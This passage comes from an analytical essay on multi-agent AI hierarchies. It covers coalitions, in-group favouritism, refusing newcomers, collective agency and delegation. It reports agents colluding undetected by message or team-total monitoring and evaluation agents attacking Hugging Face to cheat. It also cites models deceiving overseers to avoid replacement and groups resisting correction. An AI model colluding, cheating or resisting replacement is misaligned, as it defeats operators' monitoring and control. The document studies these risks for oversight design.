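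The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Some pairs planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". An operator who read only the messages would raise a false alarm about these pairs. The same operator would miss other pairs that gained an advantage while sending messages that looked harmless.

A coalition's success also depended on its members' positions in the team. In the hospital task, one agent controls the supply of shared resources. When this agent belonged to a coalition instructed to favour itself, the members usually did better than the other agents. The team's overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, the same as without collusion, so an operator who checked only the team's total would not have noticed the collusion. Coalitions of ordinary departments had less power. When they tried to help themselves without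 lowering the team's result, their own regret was between 0.2 and 0.32, compared with at most 0.08 for coalitions that included the supplier.

Two remedies, reading the private channel and checking agents' claims against a shared record, each reduced collusion significantly. The audit itself is harder to apply to real work, because the auditor must know which agents belong to the coalition and what a better plan would have achieved. The tasks also consist of a single round of decisions, so they can't show whether a coalition would last.

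### Favouritism between arbitrary groups

In 1971, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues showed that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are based on something trivial, such as a preference for one abstract painter over another. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with language models.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, split 64 agents into two groups and asked them to divide points between pairs of other agents. Each agent chose from 13 options, ranging from the best for one recipient to the best for the other. When the recipients came from different groups, agents tended to favour the one from their own group. This happened under all three payoff schemes, which varied how much a gain for one recipient reduced the other's points. The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that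 the other group consisted entirely of humans. But this protection depends on the agent's beliefs, and the bias can persist if the agent is unsure whether it is dealing with a human.

An agent gives up nothing when it shares out points in this way. Yujiao Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether this matters. In most of the experiments, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and saw how others had treated it. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with one condition changed at a time. In one version, it had to give away all ten points, and in another it could keep some for itself.

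Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group minus the points it gave the other. For five of the eighteen models, the table shows how much favouritism came from the label alone and how much the ten rounds of history added.

| Model | Label, giving is free | Label, giving is costly | Added by history, giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
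| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models showed a label effect of more than 3 points when giving was free. When they could keep points, the median effect for these models fell from about 6 to about 2. With GPT-4.1 mini, deleting just the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter. Agents seem more likely to play the part of a group member when giving is free.

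History had the opposite pattern. It added little when giving was free, partly because the label had already pushed many models close to the maximum. When giving was costly, it added about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect also extended to strangers with the same label who had never played.

Chen replaced the real rounds with invented ones to find out what the agents had learned from their history. In the invented rounds for the last column of the next table, each group favoured its own members, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to it and the one from the other group had been generous.

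| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Agents mostly did what they had seen their group do, even when that meant favouring the other side. Chen therefore attributes the favouritism to conformity to a norm rather than attachment to a group. This also explains why GPT-6 Astra showed no favouritism in the live games. It split the points evenly from the start, so an even split was the only norm it saw. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly any favouritism towards its own. Personal reputation could override the norm. Eleven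 of the OpenAI models preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider, and only the four smallest stayed with their group.

The size of these effects depends on the wording of the task, especially in older and smaller models. When Chen rewrote the task in plain prose, history no longer affected GPT-4.1 mini. The nine stronger models showed the history effect with every wording.

Agents rarely left their group unless its members mistreated them. When Chen offered them a free move to another group, which for many was richer, no agents accepted in eight of the fifteen OpenAI models, and at most 10% did in six others. But after two members of an agent's own group had singled it out for mistreatment for five rounds while the rest went along, 92% to 100% of agents in fourteen of the models gave up three of their ten points to leave. A public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group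 restored the victim's attachment better than an apology or the return of the points. A coalition of such agents may hold together only as long as its members treat one another well.

### Whose wrong answer an agent accepts

Group membership can also affect what an agent believes. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with replies from seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers compared three ways of dividing the groups: by arbitrary colour, by AI model family, and by whether members were AI assistants or humans. The table shows how often a model gave up its own answer for its peers' answer.

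| Wrong majority | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|
| Peers with no group labels | 13.3% |
| Own group, average of all three divisions | 16.7% |
| Other group, arbitrary colours | 4.2% |
| Other group, a different model family | 6.9% |
| Other group, humans | 11.8% |

The models discounted wrong answers from other groups of AI agents, but again not from humans. Their response to humans didn't differ significantly from their response to unlabelled peers. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to people may keep models from discounting human opinions, or that models assume unlabelled participants are human. Humans still had less influence than the model's own kind, because models followed a wrong majority of AI assistants in 17.4% of cases.

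When a model's own group was wrong and a lone outsider gave the correct answer, the model followed its group even more often, in 21.4% of cases. If a team of agents behaves this way, a correct objection from another sub-unit could make the team more confident in its mistake.

These effects are much smaller than they are in people. In a similar 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, people conformed in 58% of cases when the majority came from their own group and in 8% when it came from another. When Soffer and colleagues had the models reason step by step, conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%, and the average differences between groups were no longer significant.

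Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, defined groups by similarity instead of labels. Each agent had a personal profile and heard from one peer with a similar profile and one with a very different profile. Agents accepted wrong answers more often from the similar peer, and this bias was stronger in subjects where the model was less accurate on its own. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers removed the profiles. Telling agents to judge arguments only on their merits reduced it more than either of two more elaborate methods. The three models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old.

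### From labels to working teams

Favouritism based on a label alone is a poor guide to how a working team will behave. Most of it disappears once an agent has something to lose, and some recent models don't show it at all. The history effect is more relevant, because agents that share a codebase for weeks build up the kind of record that Chen's agents learned from. Later members may copy the team's first few reviews, whether those were lenient or fair.

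In the version of Chen's experiment where agents lost each point they gave away, the loss was the same whichever group received the point, so an agent lost nothing extra by choosing its own group. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents would favour their group when this makes the whole system's result worse.

*Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2009) describes an experiment on favouritism among human managers at a British fruit farm. While managers received fixed wages, they favoured workers they had social ties with, regardless of ability. This raised the favoured workers' output but lowered the farm's overall performance. The researchers then had the farm pay managers a bonus based on the average productivity of the workers they managed, and the managers shifted their attention to the most able workers, whether or not they had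 ties with them.

The managers presumably kept their friends, but helping them instead of better workers now cost the managers money. This is consistent with Tirole's theory, because a supervisor whose pay depends on the result has a reason to be strict with the agent. For AI teams, this suggests training a reviewer with rewards for the quality of the finished system rather than for smooth relations with its coders. However, a lead agent often has no measure as good as the farm's, which could count the fruit picked per worker.

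Some evidence of conformity also comes from outside the laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Anderson, the agents called themselves a "swarm", and one cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents was an important cause, because it made them more ready to defer to other agents. Anderson cautions that the agents probably found one another only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have been an excuse for cheating rather than a motive.

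### When a group acts as a single agent

Checking each member of a group may not reveal what the group will do. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each agent in it does. So an operator needs a way to tell whether a sub-unit has become something like an agent with its own goal.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for whether a group counts as a collective agent. The investigator starts with a detailed causal model of the members and how they influence one another, then builds a simpler model in which a single agent takes the best available action for a single goal. The group passes if the simpler model correctly predicts the group's behavior, both when nobody interferes and when someone changes the members' preferences or circumstances. The members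 don't have to share a plan or even know about one another.

Their first example is a common design in reinforcement learning. A program called the critic predicts the reward for each action, and another called the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims only to predict accurately, and the actor only to get a high prediction. Yet if someone changes which action earns the most reward, the critic's predictions change and the actor's choice follows. The researchers prove that, in a one-step version, the pair can validly be described as a single agent that maximizes the reward. Similarly, if a coder tries to satisfy its reviewer and the reviewer tries to predict what the lead will accept, the pair could pursue the lead's approval even if neither was instructed to.

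Any behaviour is consistent with an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so Jørgensen and colleagues' test requires the collective agent to behave differently when the rest of the system changes. They also prove that a group can't be an agent in this sense if none of its members would change its policy in response to changes elsewhere, provided the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group acts.

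They then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much pollution to allow. After changing the citizens' preferences, they tested how well treating each country as one agent predicted the new pollution levels. The table compares the errors with those of a forecast that assumes nothing has changed.

| How each country decides | Error, country as one agent | Error, no change assumed |
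|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen chosen at random | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The same citizens look like a single agent under two of these rules but not under the third. The best result comes from the kind of payments that Clarke and Groves designed to encourage honest reports. An operator would like the whole system to act as one agent that pursues G, so collective agency is not a problem in itself. It becomes a problem when the goal that best predicts a sub-unit's behaviour differs from G.

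Agents can also look coordinated just because they are copies of one model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave a branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. This lowered everyone's reward, so a group with a goal of its own would have avoided it.

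An experimenter could apply the test to the pricing game by raising one seller's wholesale cost. Sellers acting as a single agent would keep the price high and leave the selling to those with lower costs. Sellers that copy one another out of habit would still match prices, and real competitors would undercut the one with the higher cost. Anthropic's agents all had the same costs, so their behaviour could reflect either a cartel or habitual copying. To test whether the consulting agents that left objectors off their emails were protecting a common goal, the experimenter could make an objector's approval necessary for finishing the proposal and see whether its colleagues started writing to it again.

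## Why an established team may refuse newcomers

A team can turn away a useful newcomer even if none of its members dislikes outsiders. Suppose three agents produce 30 points of output and divide them equally, so each gets 10. A fourth agent would raise the team's output to 36 but could produce only 2 points elsewhere. Admitting it would reduce each share to 36/4 = 9, so the three members refuse. The system then gets 30 + 2 = 32 points instead of 36.

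Under equal sharing, the members gain only if the newcomer adds more than the team's current average, which is 10. The system gains if the newcomer adds more than it would produce elsewhere, which is 2. This newcomer adds 6, so admitting it would benefit the system but reduce each member's share. The members' threshold rises with the team's average, so a team that averages 20 points per member would refuse an agent that adds 19.

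The members would accept the newcomer if they could set its share separately. If it gets 4 points, the other three split the remaining 32, or about 10.7 each, and the newcomer earns twice what it could elsewhere. Any share between 2 and 6 points leaves everyone better off. At exactly 6, the newcomer's full marginal contribution, the members still get 10 points each, so they neither gain nor lose by admitting it.

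However, the payment has to be binding. After joining, the newcomer may do the same work as the others for less than half their pay, and could then demand an equal share. Members who expect this will refuse the newcomer from the start.

### The worker-managed firm

The economist Benjamin Ward built a theory of the firm on this incentive in *The Firm in Illyria* (1958). In his model, workers run the firm and choose the number of members that gives each the highest income after a fixed charge for capital. An ordinary firm hires as long as one more worker brings in more than the wage, but the worker-managed firm stops sooner when its members earn more than that wage.

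The fixed charge makes newcomers more welcome, because each one pays part of it. Suppose the three-member team pays $18 for equipment and sells its 30 units. With a fourth member, it would sell 36.

| Price per unit | Income each, three members | Income each, four members | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4.00 | $4.50 | Admit |
| $2 | $14.00 | $13.50 | Refuse |

When the price doubles, the value of the newcomer's work also doubles, from $6 to $12, yet the team now refuses the newcomer. This illustrates the best-known result of Ward's theory, which is that a worker-managed firm may want fewer members when its product becomes more valuable. Real cooperatives mostly adjust pay instead of membership when prices change, perhaps because it is hard to expel a colleague. The theory also predicts that members may refuse newcomers, which is easier than expelling a colleague.

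AI agents don't earn an income, but an operator can create the same incentive by accident. If a team divides a fixed computing budget equally, each newcomer leaves less for the others. If the operator ranks teams by output per agent, a team improves its rank by refusing anyone below its average. Similarly, a lead agent trained on points scored per token would learn to leave out useful helpers that add fewer points per token than the team's average, even if no agent wants anything for itself.

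### Whether the group has to consent

Game theorists study such choices as hedonic games, in which each agent cares only about who else is in its own group. They define several kinds of stability, which differ in who can block a move:

- An arrangement is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another existing group or work alone. The group it wants to join has no say.
- It is individually stable if no agent can make such a move without leaving some member of the receiving group worse off. In effect, every member has a veto.
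- It is core-stable if no set of agents could form a new group that all of them would prefer.

The three-member team with the fourth agent outside is not Nash-stable, because the outsider would get 9 points instead of 2 by joining. But it is individually stable, because each member would lose a point by admitting the outsider. The members' veto therefore keeps the less productive arrangement in place. The team of four is best for the system, but it isn't core-stable under equal sharing, because the original three could leave together and get 10 points each again.

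In April 2026, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, applied this theory to language models. Their model credits a group with its best member's score in each of several skills, averages those scores, subtracts a cost of coordination, and divides the result equally. For a group of k members:

value per member = (average of the best scores − 0.15 × k^1.3) / k

The paper's appendix gives an example with one skill, in which a strong agent scores 1 and a weak one 0.4. Alone, they get 0.85 and 0.25. Together, they get 0.316 each. The weak agent always wants to join and the strong one always wants to leave, so no arrangement is Nash-stable. If the strong agent could refuse, the two would stay apart. In this example, that is also best for the system, because their combined value is 1.10 apart and only 0.63 together. A refusal therefore isn't evidence of a problem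 until someone has compared what the newcomer would add to the team with what it would achieve elsewhere.

The experiment used six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They had to form groups to answer questions that called for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, the agents considered whether to stay or move, and one could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods of choosing groups. The table shows how often the resulting groups were stable under four of the methods.

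| How agents chose | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% |
| Asked directly for a preference | 41.8% |
| Asked to reason step by step | 58.4% |
| Led through skills, gaps, likely results and coordination costs | 73.2% |

With the last method, the share of stable outcomes fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. Guo and colleagues found that stability depended mainly on whether agents gave the same answer when asked twice.

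An agent in this experiment could join any group it liked, and the members had no vote, so the results don't show whether language models refuse newcomers. They also don't show that the agents found good groups. By the paper's formula and skill scores, each of the six agents would get more than 0.5 by working alone and at most 0.19 in a pair. Larger groups would do even worse, so the only stable arrangement should have been six agents working separately, yet the groups averaged about two members. The researchers tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so the 73.2% measures the agents' stated preferences. All three models date from 2024.

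### Fear of replacement

A member may also refuse a newcomer for being too good. In *Incentives in Academics*, Carmichael (1988) argues that universities give professors tenure because departments wouldn't otherwise be willing to hire the best candidates. Suppose a professor with a score of 6 has to choose between candidates who score 5 and 9, and the university will later keep only the better of the professor and the new hire. The professor would keep the job by choosing the 5 and lose it by choosing the 9. With tenure, the professor could choose the 9 without risk. A critic in the Canadian magazine Policy Options finds the argument unconvincing.

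The argument depends on who can recognize talent. In *The economic justification for academic tenure* (2007), Carmichael points out that academic knowledge has become so wide and deep that administrators must rely on a department's members to identify new hires. A sports team's managers can see for themselves who plays well, so they don't need the older players' opinions and don't offer them tenure.

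Friebel and Raith (2004), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, study the same fear in a hierarchy. A manager recruits a worker, and top management may later replace the manager with that worker. An able worker helps an unproductive manager keep the job by making the unit more likely to succeed, but she may also tell top management that she is the better of the two.

In the model, which their 2001 working paper sets out in detail, the worker's message gets through with probability φ. If it does, top management fires the manager and promotes the worker. If it doesn't, the manager stays only if the unit succeeds. Suppose an unproductive manager's unit succeeds 60% of the time with an able worker and 30% with a weak one. The manager's chance of staying is then:

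- 0.6 × (1 − φ) with an able worker
- 0.3 with a weak worker

If we ignore the effort of recruiting, the manager prefers the weak worker whenever φ is above one half. A productive manager has no reason to prefer a weak worker, because no worker can claim to be better than that manager.

Friebel and Raith conclude that a firm can sometimes do better by enforcing a chain of command, in which workers may report only to their own manager. The firm learns less about bad managers, but those managers become more willing to recruit able people. In the working paper, Friebel and Raith discuss other remedies, such as guaranteeing the manager's job, promoting by seniority, promoting able workers into other units, or leaving recruitment to a central department. As evidence, they cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9% had subordinates appraise their superiors. That fits the theory, though firms may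 have other reasons to avoid such appraisals.

A chain of command would be a risky remedy in an AI hierarchy. If a lead has dropped a limit, the operator may find out only from a subagent that bypasses the lead to report it.

Either theory would apply to AI agents only if an incumbent had some influence over who joins, risked losing its post to the newcomer, and acted differently because of that risk. Some agent systems already have the first two features. In *EvoTeam* (2026), the lead agent, called the Chairman, decides which candidates to activate. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), the lead recruits and dismisses teammates, and can lose the post to another agent that the system has "promoted in competition". This arrangement is close to Friebel and Raith's setting.

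The remaining condition is the doubtful one, because a lead agent that exists for only one task has little to protect and may not know that a recruit could replace it. In experiments that Rauba and colleagues cite, models deceived their human overseers to avoid being replaced, so it is at least conceivable that a lead agent would also try to avoid replacement.

Selection could produce the same behaviour without a motive. Suppose a system keeps the leads that remain in charge after many rounds of competition and copies their instructions into new leads. Leads that happen to recruit weak teammates face fewer challengers, so their habits would spread. A designer can reduce this risk by judging leads on the system's result, regardless of who is in charge at the end.

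Carmichael's argument also requires that incumbents judge candidates better than the operator can. Like the sports manager, an operator who can run every candidate on the same tests doesn't need the team's opinion. The argument is stronger for work that is hard to score, such as legal strategy. In that case, a guarantee may be less of a burden for an operator than for a university. A displaced lead in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* keeps its specialist role and loses only the authority to recruit, dismiss and submit the final answer.

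### Conventions that strangers can't follow

A team can also shut out newcomers without anyone deciding to. Agents that train together develop habits that work only among themselves. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues show this with a simple game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth.

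Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 point every time. But nothing distinguishes those nine, so another pair will probably settle on a different one. Agents from different pairs match only one time in nine, and average 0.11 points. Other-play trains an agent as if its partner might have shuffled the labels on the nine identical levers. The agent learns to choose the tenth lever, which earns 0.1 points less with a familiar partner but earns 0.9 points with any stranger trained the same way.

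The researchers also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few hints. During training, agents can develop a private convention, such as using a hint about colour to mean "play your newest card". One kind of agent averaged about 24 points out of 25 with its training partners, but only about 2.5 with agents from separate runs of the same training. Other-play considerably raised scores with unfamiliar partners. A Hanabi team could refuse such a partner without being hostile, because accepting it would immediately lower the team's score.

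Research on ad hoc teamwork studies how a newcomer can cooperate with partners it has never met. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced the idea in 2005, and Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. In earlier work, agents mostly could not communicate or could do so only in very restricted ways. Language models can talk freely, so one might expect them to agree on conventions as they work.

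In the 2026 version of the paper, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues tested this with 32 models. Each of two agents saw half of a maze, and both had to agree on every move. Almost all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone, even when the single agent received the same two half-maps. One pair failed because one agent gave coordinates with the row first and the other assumed the column came first.

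The opening messages had a lasting effect. When OpenAI's o3 started the conversation with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When GPT-4.1 mini started, they scored 0.62, partly because o3 copied its partner's vague style. Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weaker agents helped less the longer they had been talking. A capable newcomer may therefore be of little use even after a team accepts it, because it adopts the team's poor habits.

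Partners running on the same model also disagreed less, with 40% lower odds of any conflict than mixed pairs. A team that wants to avoid conflict therefore has a reason to prefer copies of its own model, besides the tendency that Soffer and colleagues found to trust answers from the same model family. These models are from 2025, so the size of the effects has probably changed.

### Guarding a resource

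Agents can also learn to exclude others deliberately. Julien Perolat and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put learning agents in a simulated field of apples. Apples grow back faster where more remain, and not at all once a patch is bare. Each agent is rewarded only for the apples it collects, and can fire a beam that briefly removes another agent from the game.

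At first the agents collected apples clumsily and the supply lasted. As they became more efficient, they stripped the field and everyone's rewards fell. Later they learned to use the beam, which left fewer agents collecting at once, and the apples recovered. On maps where walls enclosed some patches, an agent could learn to keep others out by guarding the entrance, and to harvest its patch slowly enough for it to last. Rewards also became more unequal.

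No one told these agents to be territorial. Keeping others out benefited them because each agent harvests more from a patch when fewer share it, much as in the three-member team. Exclusion also protected the resource, which had some benefit for the system, but each agent was defending its own harvest. The experiment shows that individuals can learn to exclude others, but it doesn't show whether a team would learn to do it together.

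### Newcomers in language-model teams

Several recent experiments add an agent to an established group of language models or replace one of its members. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to solve problems together. After 20 stages of training, they replaced the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with a newer one with 8 billion. The team's score on competition mathematics problems immediately dropped by 18%, then gradually recovered.

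The drop largely disappeared when the researchers first adjusted the newcomer on 500 samples from the team's conversations, so that its messages stayed close to those of the agent it replaced. The team with the adjusted newcomer ended well ahead of the team with the unadjusted one, and also did better than a team that restarted its training from scratch.

An operator who judged the larger model by its first results would have rejected it. Teammates optimizing only for the system's overall result would also have rejected it if they had to decide immediately. A trial period therefore has to be long enough for the newcomer to learn the team's habits, or the team will reject agents that would have improved it.

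In other experiments, the newcomer has to work out the group's rules. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer with errands to run joins five to nine other agents in a simulated place such as a café. The group follows a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as using only one of the doors or queuing in a zigzag. Any agent that breaks the rule gets a red cross that everyone can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule before the test. The table shows how often it then reached its goals, and how often it reached all of them without breaking the rule.

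| Newcomer | Goals reached | All goals reached, rule kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 99.7% | 90.7% |

Sol's main difficulty was learning the rule, which it could mostly follow afterward. The models learned chiefly from their own penalties, less from other agents' penalties, and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly. In one run, Sol wrongly inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without a penalty, but dropped the rule only after receiving a penalty itself. People reported relying more on watching others.

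In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used exclusion as the penalty. Two established agents shared their answers to difficult questions with a newcomer only if its messages followed a hidden rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". Otherwise they replied "No response." A newcomer that had only a record of past conversations rarely learned the rule, so it got little help and its accuracy stayed below 30%.

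Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer an extra component that studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's messages to match. This helped, though how much depended on the rule and the model. The component also copied meaningless habits that the researchers had added to the group's messages, even when copying them carried a penalty. An operator could avoid much of this trouble by writing down the team's conventions and giving them to every new member. Sol's improvement in *NormGym* suggests that this would work for rules that someone can state, but a team's members may not know all of their own rules.

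### Has an agent team refused a newcomer?

None of these experiments recorded an established team of AI agents choosing on its own to refuse a useful newcomer, so such refusal is still a prediction for working agent hierarchies. The researchers scripted the silence in *Reading the Room*, and the other agents in *NormGym* followed fixed programs. The copies of Claude that locked one another out of a codebase were rivals with incompatible instructions, and the consulting agents that stopped emailing objectors were cutting off existing colleagues.

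Group favouritism makes the prediction more plausible, but the prediction still needs a direct test. Chen cites an audit in which most of the collective effects reported in groups of language models vanished or reversed under proper controls.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests one model at a time while keeping the rest of the team the same. To test refusal, an experimenter could instead keep the candidate the same, offer it to copies of a team under different conditions, and let the members vote. If they refused when rewards were shared equally but accepted when the experimenter rewarded the candidate separately, the sharing rule would be the cause. If they refused only when the candidate could take a member's post, the risk of being replaced would be the more likely cause. If they refused only after a trial in which the team's score fell, the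 experimenter could repeat the trial with a candidate that had already learned the team's conventions.

Even members that cared only about the system objective couldn't tell whether refusing a candidate was a mistake unless they also knew what the candidate could produce elsewhere.

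## Who should decide: the lead agent or the sub-units

For many decisions in a hierarchy, no single agent has all the relevant information. For example, a lead agent may know what a candidate could produce elsewhere, but the team knows more about its own work. The operator can have the sub-units report to the lead and let the lead decide, or have them talk to one another and decide for themselves. Some information gets lost or distorted either way.

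### Two divisions that need to match

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model this choice for a firm with two divisions. Each division makes one decision, such as how to design a product for its region. Customers in the two regions want different things, but the firm saves money if the designs are alike. Each manager knows only their own region, and headquarters knows neither. Division 1's profit is

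π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where d₁ and d₂ are the two decisions, θ₁ is the decision that would suit Division 1's own conditions best, and K₁ is the most it can earn. The first squared term is the loss from a poor fit with local conditions, and the second is the loss from failing to match the other division. The number δ measures how much matching matters. Division 2's profit has the same form.

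Headquarters wants to maximize total profit. Manager 1 maximizes λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂, where π₁ and π₂ are the profits of Divisions 1 and 2, and λ lies between 1/2 and 1. The manager cares equally about both divisions when λ is 1/2 and only about Division 1 when λ is 1. Two sub-units whose modules exchange data are in a similar position, since each has a format that suits its own module but both lose if the formats differ.

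Suppose δ is 1, headquarters knows that θ₂ is 0, and only Manager 1 knows that θ₁ is 4. The table shows what happens if headquarters believes Manager 1's report and chooses the best compromise.

| Report | d₁ | d₂ | Division 1's loss | Division 2's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 (false) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

A manager who cares only about their own division has a reason to exaggerate its conditions to headquarters. Headquarters expects this and discounts what it hears. As a result, the manager can credibly reveal only a range that contains the true value, and the range gets wider the further that value is from the average. Headquarters therefore knows least about a division when its conditions are most unusual.

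The managers also exaggerate to each other, because each wants the other to move closer. They exaggerate more than they would to headquarters, which cares about both divisions, but the gap narrows as matching becomes more important. If δ rises from 1 to 4, the exaggeration that a purely self-interested manager would like headquarters to believe grows from 50% to 80%, because headquarters gives local conditions less weight. The exaggeration he would like the other manager to believe shrinks from 200% to 125%, because the other manager has more reason to listen.

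The paper's main result is that if λ is above 1/2 but below 17/28 (about 0.61), the firm does better to let the managers decide, however much matching matters. At that upper limit, each manager values a dollar of the other division's profit at about 65 cents. Above that limit, headquarters should decide only when matching matters enough and the managers are sufficiently biased.

The next table uses the paper's formulas to calculate, for six cases, how much larger the firm's expected loss is than it would be if headquarters knew everything.

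| Weight on own division (λ) | Importance of matching (δ) | Headquarters decides | Managers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 16.2% | 10.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 14.5% | 20.4% |

The managers' advantage in the third row is tiny. When their interests are this close and matching matters a lot, it hardly makes a difference who decides. Reducing the managers' bias helps much more, because it cuts the extra loss under both arrangements.

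The result also depends on the managers deciding at the same time. If one decides first, it can choose what suits it and leave the other to adjust. Headquarters then does better whenever matching matters enough, even if the managers are only slightly biased. Sub-units that work in parallel resemble the original model, while a sub-unit that publishes its data format before the others start resembles the manager that decides first.

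General Motors illustrates why aligned interests matter. Before 1918, each of its division managers had a contract for a share of that division's profits, whatever the corporation earned. The company later kept the divisions largely independent but set up committees where they could exchange ideas. It also introduced a bonus plan that rewarded managers for the corporation's profit as well as their division's. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, wrote that the bonus plan mattered almost as much as the system of coordination. BP made similar changes in the 1990s after splitting its exploration business into almost 50 semi-autonomous units. These cases fit the theory, but Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical test of it.

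The theory may fit AI agents less well. It assumes that reports to headquarters become less reliable because managers exaggerate on purpose. A subagent's summary can also mislead the lead agent by being too short, but there is no obvious reason for this problem to get worse as matching becomes more important. The model also rules out payments that depend on reports, such as the ones Groves designed, but a builder could use them in training.

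### Formal and real authority

Giving a lead agent the right to decide doesn't ensure that it controls the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. A boss who knows too little to judge a proposal will usually approve it, for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate who proposed it then has real authority without formal authority. A lead agent that can't check a sub-unit's work is in the same position as the boss.

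Suppose the best option is worth 10 points to the lead, and the sub-unit's favourite option is worth 6 on average. If the lead keeps the right to decide, it finds the best option itself 20% of the time. Otherwise it approves the sub-unit's proposal, and the sub-unit has one half of the time. The lead can expect

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 4.4 points.

If the lead gives the decision away, the sub-unit investigates harder, because nobody can overrule it. Suppose it now finds its favourite option 80% of the time. The lead has less reason to investigate, so it finds the best option only 10% of the time, and the sub-unit takes its suggestion only when it has found nothing itself. The lead can expect

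0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 5 points.

Delegation is better in this example, even though the sub-unit often doesn't pick the lead's best option. But if the lead already knew enough to find that option at least 60% of the time, it should keep the decision, because the sub-unit's favourite is worth only 60% as much.

Delegation helps here only because it makes the sub-unit work harder. If delegating did not change how likely the sub-unit and the lead were to find their options, the lead would lose nothing by keeping the right to decide. People may well give up on proposals that a boss is likely to reject. It is less clear that a language model searches less thoroughly because a lead might overrule it, so this argument for granting formal authority is weaker for subagents than for employees.

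The distinction itself applies well to AI agents. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment had both kinds of authority, since it could edit any file and was responsible for testing the whole program. The lead that could only advise on the shared token budget had influence but no formal authority.

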